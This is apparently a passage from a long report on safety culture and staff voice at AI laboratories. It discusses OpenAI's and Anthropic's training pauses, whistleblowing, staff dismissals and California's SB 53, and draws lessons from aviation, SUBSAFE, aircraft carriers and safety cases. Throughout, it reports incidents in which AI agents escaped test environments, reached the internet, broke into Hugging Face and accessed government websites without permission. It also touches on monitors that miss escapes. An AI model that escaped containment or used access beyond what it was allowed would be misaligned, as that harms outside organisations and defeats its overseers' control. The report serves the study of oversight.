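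In November, Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to help develop later ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in general releases of new advanced models too, but notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes only the training delay. It reports that Anthropic is moving dozens of engineers to safety and security work, continuing smaller research, and promising to extend the delay if progress is poor.

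By early December, there was no public sign that either company had dropped any of its permanent rules. This is only weak evidence that all the rules were still being followed, because staff would notice a neglected rule long before outsiders did.

### Are a few months enough to tell?

There is little evidence of erosion so far. No permanent rule is known to have lapsed, and OpenAI responded to the September escape at least as strongly as it had responded in July. The September escape was much less serious, since the model gained only limited internet access. Even so, OpenAI's own monitor detected the problem, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

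But four months would be too short to detect a gradual decline. Suppose the two companies have twelve new rules between them, and each rule has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in any year. The chance of seeing no lapse in the first four months would be about 66 per cent. After five years, about five of the twelve would have lapsed. Outsiders also could not see a decline as gradual as the one among the borrowers in Sierra Leone.

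New incidents also kept staff aware of the danger. OpenAI's agents escaped again two months after the Hugging Face attack, and staff were still worried in late November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of both companies were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratory. Neither company had decided to stop all releases. In the experiments by Szekely and colleagues, the clearest erosion began after the risk fell, and the laboratories had seen no comparable fall in risk.

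A more useful test would come after a year without a public incident, when the monitoring would still be slowing research and using computing power but its benefits would be harder to see. An investigator could compare how many alarms led to a pause in the first month and a year later, and have someone outside the company recheck a sample of the alarms that staff had called false.

### Fear of lawsuits, or fear of the models?

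The companies may also have acted mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability, although Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Anthropic also had investors to consider, since it was listed on the stock market on 19 November.

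Some of the timing fits this explanation. OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before a White House meeting on AI and its own developer conference. It announced its September pause within about a week, but didn't disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A company concerned about its image would want to publicise a pause sooner than a restart.

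However, Anthropic began some of its work before any of these incidents became public. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, though it did not describe this work publicly until the end of August. Its security effort also began in the spring, but Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in protecting its models from theft.

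OpenAI's September pause is harder to interpret. The model that reached the internet during training did not break into a company, so the direct legal risk seems to have been small. But Beaumont connects the pause with OpenAI's disclosure that agents had accessed government websites without permission, which could have caused far more trouble with the authorities. OpenAI could have paused because it feared both the models and the consequences for itself.

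These motives need not conflict, and the threat of a lawsuit can make a company safer even if its executives care only about money. But the motive affects how long the caution lasts. Staff who believe that managers stopped a run because it was dangerous learn that their colleagues value safety. If they believe the lawyers stopped it, they may expect the rules to relax once the lawyers lose interest. It would be easier to tell the motives apart after an escape that harmed nobody outside the company and that no journalist or regulator knew about, but only the company's own staff would see how the company responded.

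## Can staff raise a safety concern and change a decision?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no new protections. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than most that a release date affected safety work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

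A warning improves safety only after three steps: someone speaks up, someone with authority listens, and that person changes the decision. The two employees completed the first step and perhaps the second. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who see a hazard speak up, half of their warnings reach someone with authority, and 30 per cent of those warnings change the decision. Then 9 per cent of hazards lead to a change, and persuading everyone to speak up would raise this only to 15 per cent. That increase might not last, because people who see warnings ignored have less reason to speak up next time.

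### Fear and futility

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, defines "psychological safety" as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. Recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. A researcher who did not know these results then observed the units. Nurses in the units with high recorded rates talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in some of the others feared blame.

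The study covered only eight units, so it proves little, but it shows why a low count of reported problems can mislead. A laboratory whose staff file many concerns may be safer than one whose staff file none. Edmondson's later study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company (1999) found that psychologically safer teams asked for more feedback and discussed more of their errors, and that these behaviors were associated with better performance.

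In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence across a whole organisation often starts with managers who dislike bad news and assume that they know best. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for employees to pass information up. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and newcomers learn this from them without ever trying to speak up themselves.

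With Patricia Hewlin, they later interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Eighty-five per cent had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for example as a troublemaker. The figure includes anyone who had felt unable to speak up even once, so it does not measure how often employees keep concerns to themselves.

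Staff who are afraid to raise a concern need a different remedy from those who think raising one is futile. A promise not to punish anyone may reassure a frightened tester, but it does little for a colleague who raised three problems last year and never got an answer.

### Getting a warning to the right person

Outsiders who find flaws in OpenAI's security have also had trouble getting its attention. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, told the Times that his team used OpenAI's official programme to report a bug that exposed users' private chats. The report made no progress until he contacted friends at the company and its head of security. When researchers at the firm Hacktron showed that they could break into OpenAI's systems, the head of security told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI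 paid them $6,500. The company says it took immediate action on such reports.

Wardle's experience suggests that a formal channel may work less well than knowing the right person, which puts new employees at a disadvantage. Some of OpenAI's own staff saw similar delays over a longer period. Five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said employees were raising security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

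A warning can also fail because the person who receives it is not the one making the decision, as structural secrecy would predict. But some warnings get through all three steps. DT Next reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company had gone through the Hugging Face attack and another escape, so executives may have been more willing to listen than in the spring.

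### The price of speaking in an AI laboratory

Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares or similar rights that vest, or become hers, gradually, typically over four years. If she leaves or loses her job, she usually loses whatever has not vested. Suppose she has $3 million still to vest and thinks objecting to a launch would raise her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points. Objecting then has an expected cost to her of $150,000, while everyone would share the benefit of a safer model. In September 2026, The Irish Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to list their shares within a year, which gave employees another reason to stay on good terms with their employer. Shares that have already vested can have the opposite effect, because a rich employee can afford to quit.

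Only a few companies build frontier models, and their managers often know one another. A skilled researcher who loses her job will probably find another quickly, but it may not be at one of these companies. She may also think that leaving would reduce her influence over how the most dangerous models are built.

Confidentiality can hinder even someone willing to take these risks, because she may be unable to explain a technical danger without revealing how a model works. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, and told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. Anthropic has an obvious reason to protect its designs, but some researchers at OpenAI were worried about designs that lead a model to write down fewer steps of its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

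There is less evidence about how laboratories' rewards for launching products compare with their rewards for delaying them. The executives' reply to the two OpenAI employees shows which goal mattered more on that occasion, but no laboratory publishes figures on whom it promotes.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity that had already vested. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this practice to at least 2019 and notes that the equity was often most of a person's total pay.

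The agreements became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign one and told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *OpenAI Exodus*, a compilation of the departures, puts his equity at 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Others leaving the company had faced the same choice for at least five years, and none had made it public. Piper reported that people who signed could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.

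After her article, OpenAI told former employees it would not take away their vested equity. It removed the clause from its exit papers and released most of those who had signed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Later that year, the company published a policy on how employees can raise concerns.

These changes removed the threat to vested equity, but staff still had an ordinary duty of confidentiality. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

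### Three dismissals

By September 2026, some OpenAI employees were openly criticising the company. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

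Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, gives both sides of OpenAI's firing of three researchers. OpenAI suspected them of leaking secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the messages were not the only reason.

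The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the outside investigation, so talking to the investigators was part of his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, though she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. All three researchers say they never received a written explanation.

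OpenAI would have good reason to dismiss someone who leaked its designs, and outsiders cannot judge the case without seeing OpenAI's evidence. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers have an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot easily measure this kind of fear.

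OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". That promise would have been easier to believe if OpenAI had told each researcher in writing which rule they had broken. Korbak also asked laboratories to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors, which could protect company secrets as well as employees.

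A similar dispute had arisen earlier, after OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. They are probably right, but a company that fired someone for a legitimate reason would also struggle to prove it. After the October dismissals, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

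### What staff said in public in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly within a week of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company reasons to influence its users' behaviour, as WSFL reports. Her argument was about revenue, and it would apply even if OpenAI had no rivals. OpenAI had earlier said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving.

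David Robinson's criticism later in the year was more directly about haste. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take enough care. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* describes his main target, "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear. People Matters reports that he wanted laboratories to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error, and thought the culture needed to change more than any particular rule.

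Robinson also considered staying to fight for change but concluded that the pace of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, laboratories could miss warnings even where nobody is afraid to give them, because people preparing the next launch have no time to argue about how the company handles launches. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had done both that autumn.

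Axios's November report on unreleased models, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. It also reported that some employees feared their executives would put profits before safety, and that several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and gave its delayed training run as an example.

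None of these people were chosen at random. OpenAI alone had more than 3,000 employees in mid-2025, so even 30 of them speaking to Axios would have been about 1 per cent of its staff. Satisfied employees have little reason to call a journalist, which makes the testimony more negative than average opinion. Frightened employees may also avoid journalists, which has the opposite effect. The testimony is useful evidence about particular events, especially when emails support it, but it cannot show how common a concern is. An anonymous climate survey, run by an outsider and answered by most of the staff, would show that much better.

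### Leaving quietly and leaving loudly

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. They would also have complained the most, so their departure makes further decline easier. Suppose six people in a team of ten insist on finishing every safety test. If three of them leave and the company replaces them with people who go along with the majority, only three of the ten still insist. Those three have not changed their minds, but each has fewer allies, and a newcomer will see most of the team cutting tests short.

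By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The article also found that, excluding administrative and communications staff, only three of the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for safety research still worked at OpenAI. One of those three, Collin Burns, appears in a list of further departures that Fortune (2024) published in August.

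These numbers do not include any cautious people OpenAI hired in the same period. Some of those who left took their influence to a competitor. Jan Leike and John Schulman, for example, joined Anthropic, so the industry as a whole lost less than OpenAI did.

A public resignation can prompt other staff to speak openly and executives to respond. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". One Anthropic employee told colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Over the next few days, safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own fears under their names, and staff urged executives to pause development. Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling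 for slower progress four days after the resignation.

This fits Bicchieri's account of norms. People who had kept their worries to private chats learned that many colleagues shared them and approved of voicing them, which made it easier for the next person to speak. But opinion was already changing. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. Coxon said that such incidents had increased his concern, so the attack may have caused both his resignation and much of the response to it.

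The response also shows that staff can get their companies to agree with them without changing a decision. By late November, the companies had endorsed a slower pace but were also releasing new models, and the staff who spoke to Axios still feared that their executives would choose profits. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives before the attack had made a much more specific request, for better monitoring of certain tests. It would have been easier for others to check whether OpenAI had done this.

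### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for whistleblowers at frontier laboratories. The law (text published by FindLaw) bans retaliation against certain employees who report either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI safety law. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

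The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the person who made the report every month and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. These duties help with the second step because they make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. But three months may be longer than the time between two launches, and the duties do not require directors to change a decision.

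The protection has several gaps:

- **Who is covered.** Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have protection when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. A product engineer who stumbles on a hazard might not qualify.
- **Contractors.** Late amendments removed them from the bill, as a paper from the California State Assembly records. The tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations ran in another company's environment, and people doing such work may have no protection under this law.
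- **How serious the danger must be.** A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack might have struggled to argue that it would be that bad.
- **Who receives the report.** The law's list does not include journalists or outside safety groups such as METR. It therefore offers little help to someone who, like the researchers OpenAI fired, gets into trouble over conversations with an outside group.

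The California Legislature's bill allows a worker who wins a case to recover attorney's fees. That lowers the cost of suing, but she still has to convince a court that her report led to the punishment.

Federal law adds little protection, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees and the laws for private companies mostly deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as still pending on 5 November.

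### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has a system for reporting ordinary mistakes and hazards well before a situation calls for whistleblowing. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not know.

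The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA. Its analysts can contact the reporter for details, and they remove anything that identifies the reporter before sharing the report. The FAA pays for the system but does not learn who made a report unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

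The FAA also gives people a reason to report. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, as long as they reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the person's first in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

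People trust the system enough to have sent it more than two million reports, which NASA uses to issue alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and faulty equipment. It is much harder to show that the system has prevented accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, warning systems and training have also improved, and nobody has compared similar airlines with and without the reporting system. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean that a hazard has become more common or just that more people are reporting it.

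This system would need changes to work for AI. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it is the body that would otherwise punish them. An AI researcher mainly fears her employer, so she would need a promise from the company not to punish her, or a law forbidding it. Her identity would also be harder to hide, since only a few people might know about the test that worried her.

The system's other purpose, warning competitors about a hazard, could transfer more easily. An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission about two months before Anthropic began searching its records. If that team could have reported the incident confidentially to a body that alerted other laboratories, Anthropic might have found its own breaches several weeks sooner.

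## Which designs inside an organisation keep safety norms in force?

A warning from staff changes a decision only if someone has the power to act on it and a reason to do so. Organisations that run submarines, aircraft carriers, factories and oil platforms have tried several ways to provide both. Some give a separate office the power to stop work, and some give that power to even the most junior person on duty. Others change what supervisors talk about and reward, or require a team to show that its work is safe before continuing. Each of these designs has worked in some places and failed in others, and AI laboratories have begun to copy parts of them.

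### SUBSAFE, an independent safety authority

The US Navy's submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, sets out the Navy's best guess at the cause. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but on a "not-to-delay vessel basis", which gave the schedule priority over the inspections. Fourteen per cent were substandard, so the whole submarine may have had more than 400 bad joints. At least one of them probably failed and flooded the engine room.

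Within two months, the Navy set up its Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. It is an example of an independent safety authority, a person or body that can stop work on safety grounds and does not report to those responsible for the schedule. SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three offices:

- Programme managers look after cost, schedule and performance, and must also follow the safety requirements.
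- The technical authority consists of expert engineers who set the standards. A manager who wants an exception needs their approval, and they have to identify the risk first.
- The safety and quality assurance office runs the programme and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including contractors.

Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence for its safety to a senior official, with the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem. The evidence must include records from the work itself, such as weld forms and signed test results. Without these records, the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, even if it was done well.

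Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, a manager who wants an exception to the rules has to ask an engineer who is not responsible for the delivery date. This makes it harder for departures from the rules to become normal. At NASA, by contrast, managers who wanted to keep the shuttle flying also decided whether lost foam counted as an anomaly.

SUBSAFE's record is impressive but hard to interpret. Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia, still counted only that one loss.

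However, most of the earlier losses happened before the end of the Second World War. Between then and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost about one submarine every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven in the following 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 per cent. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in losses. But of the three post-war losses, one followed a battery explosion and another a collision, whereas SUBSAFE covers only flooding and the ability to recover from it. Better designs and other safety programmes probably contributed too.

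SUBSAFE began to weaken in its third decade. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had started to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. The safety and quality assurance office became an independent organisation only in 1985, as part of the effort to correct this. In a lecture reported by NAVSEA, the naval command that runs SUBSAFE, Sullivan described a cycle in which complacency leads to another tragedy.

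The Navy now makes its staff listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, told WHRO that even the annual memorials for Thresher are part of the safety culture. Such reminders may become less effective over time, as they seem to have done for the borrowers in Sierra Leone, but the audits continue whether or not anyone feels worried that year.

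SUBSAFE also survived serious rivalry with the Soviet Union, which was building submarines quickly in the same decades and lost several of them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an American submarine delivered a month late was almost as useful as one delivered on time, while a model released a month after a rival's may have lost many of its customers.

### NASA's version after Columbia

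The Columbia Accident Investigation Board presented SUBSAFE and the Navy's nuclear reactor programme as models for NASA. It recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding, control over technical requirements and exceptions, and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA already knew about the Navy's methods. According to Sullivan, the two organisations had been comparing safety practices since August 2002, and naval staff spent a week at the Kennedy Space Center in January 2003, shortly before the Columbia accident. That October, Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, described the safety culture of the Navy's reactor programme, which he directed. The director serves for eight years, and so is still in the post after many deadlines have passed and the people who set them have left.

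NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority and gave selected engineers formal power over particular subjects, much as the Navy does. It later moved much of this authority to the engineering organisations at its field centres. The new system faced a test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, took part in the review before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. They recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned more of the foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Both men accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July.

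This was better than the Challenger decision, because the person responsible knew about the objections and everyone could see who had made the choice. But the two officials could only advise, and the schedule was again one of the reasons to fly. The safe return proved little, since a single flight can succeed even when the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

### Letting the person who sees the danger stop the work

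A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous operation for long periods with far fewer accidents than one would expect from its hazards. In the 1980s, the Berkeley researchers Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts looked for such organisations in air traffic control, electricity supply and the US Navy. Their best-known article, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), describes flight operations on aircraft carriers.

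An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, with fuel, weapons and running engines close together. Many of the crew are barely out of school and will leave within a few years. In quiet periods, orders come down through the ranks. When the pace rises or something goes wrong, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must suspend flights immediately if he sees a danger, without asking anyone. Officers may criticise his judgement later, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often praise him in public if he was right.

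In a story from the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

This design gets around structural secrecy because the person with the information does not have to persuade several layers of managers before anything happens. The ceremony also taught everyone who watched it that their superiors approved of stopping. Because its crew changes often, a carrier has to keep teaching this lesson, and so does a laboratory that triples its staff in a year.

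The evidence is mostly descriptive. Rochlin and his colleagues studied organisations chosen for their good records, but did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad records. Studies of accidents have the opposite weakness, because they examine organisations that failed without comparing them with similar ones that did not.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had exploded by accident, so the organisations in charge looked highly reliable. Sagan found a long series of near misses, some of which officials had concealed or explained away. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take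 off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. A good record can therefore depend partly on luck, and an extra safety device can create a new danger.

Leveson and three colleagues raised different objections in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). The technology in the original studies was relatively stable and well understood, so crews could learn from long experience. Safety also conflicted less with other goals. An aircraft carrier in peacetime spends much of its time training, can stop flights for an hour with little loss, and has no commercial rivals. Leveson's group also warned that people on the spot may see only part of a complicated system, so a choice that looks safe to them can cause trouble elsewhere.

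The Berkeley researchers had studied the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric. In 2010, one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. Investigators found serious faults in how the company had managed its pipelines. Reliable habits in one part of a company evidently do not spread to the rest by themselves.

The objection about stable technology matters most for AI. When an alarm led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board in June 2026, they did not recognise the danger, so a right to stop the test would not have helped. A deck crew knows from decades of accidents what a loose tool can do. A laboratory could partly make up for its lack of experience by listing in advance the events that always justify a halt, such as any unexplained connection between test environments.

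### Changing what supervisors talk about and reward

Dov Zohar, a psychologist who pioneered research on safety climate, thought workers judge the priority of safety mainly from what their supervisor attends to every day. If a supervisor mentions safety in training but asks only about output when work is behind, workers conclude that output comes first. Schedule pressure can change a norm in this way even if nobody gives an unsafe order.

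For *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), Zohar repeatedly interviewed workers about their recent conversations with their supervisors. Each week, supervisors in the experimental groups learned how often those conversations had concerned safety. Their own managers received the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority. The control groups carried on as before.

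Supervisors who received the feedback began to talk about safety much more often, while those in the control groups did not. In the experimental groups, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores rose. These improvements lasted through the period after the feedback ended. By then, managers had learned to do the interviews themselves, so the pressure on supervisors continued after the researchers left.

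*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes a simpler, randomised experiment. Over 12 weeks, supervisors had two private feedback sessions on how well they combined safety with production when talking to workers. Each session was based on what seven to nine workers remembered of their latest conversation with the supervisor. Eight weeks later, safety climate, teamwork and reported safety behaviour had improved. The results of separate safety audits had also improved, and these are more convincing because they do not depend on workers' opinions. But reported behaviour also changed in the control group, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement on that measure.

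No other design has such good experimental support. But these experiments lasted only months, and they concerned hazards that a supervisor can see. Supervisors can also reward the wrong kind of safety. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to need time off. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studied the visit, found that the managers paid attention to things like falls and safety harnesses. They passed through the drilling cabin while the crew was puzzling over a pressure test on the well, but did not look closely into the test. The well blew out that night and killed 11 people.

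An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake by praising teams for submitting their safety reports on time. A manager who asks a red team only whether it has finished rewards it for finishing. She could reward the inventiveness that red-teaming depends on by asking what surprised the team and giving it another week when the answer is interesting.

### Requiring evidence before work continues

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. OpenAI now requires safety cases for its agents' work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power. British law has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988 and 167 people died.

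A safety case for testing a hacking model might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the laboratory. The team would divide this into smaller claims and support each with evidence. For example, it might show that the model escapes the sealed environment in at most one run in 100, and that the monitor misses at most one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens at most once in 1,000 runs. But if the same flaw can defeat both protections, the rate could be as high as one in 100. A good safety case states such assumptions so that reviewers can challenge them.

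The design requires those who want to proceed to show that the system is safe. NASA had reversed this burden of proof before Challenger's last launch. A missing test counts against proceeding, and past success should not substitute for it, because the argument for safety has to be about this system in this setting.

In practice it often does fill the gap. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise, and the main contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

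Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She also found little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare recent AI safety cases with established practice in other industries and point out their limitations.

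### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring teams to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The requirement would cover dangers that arise long before release. The risk procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models and, for certain risks, to models the company uses internally.

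卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main steps:

1. The training team writes an argument that covers the model's behaviour, the sealed environment and the monitoring.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
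3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time. The company also needs a plan to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermines the argument.

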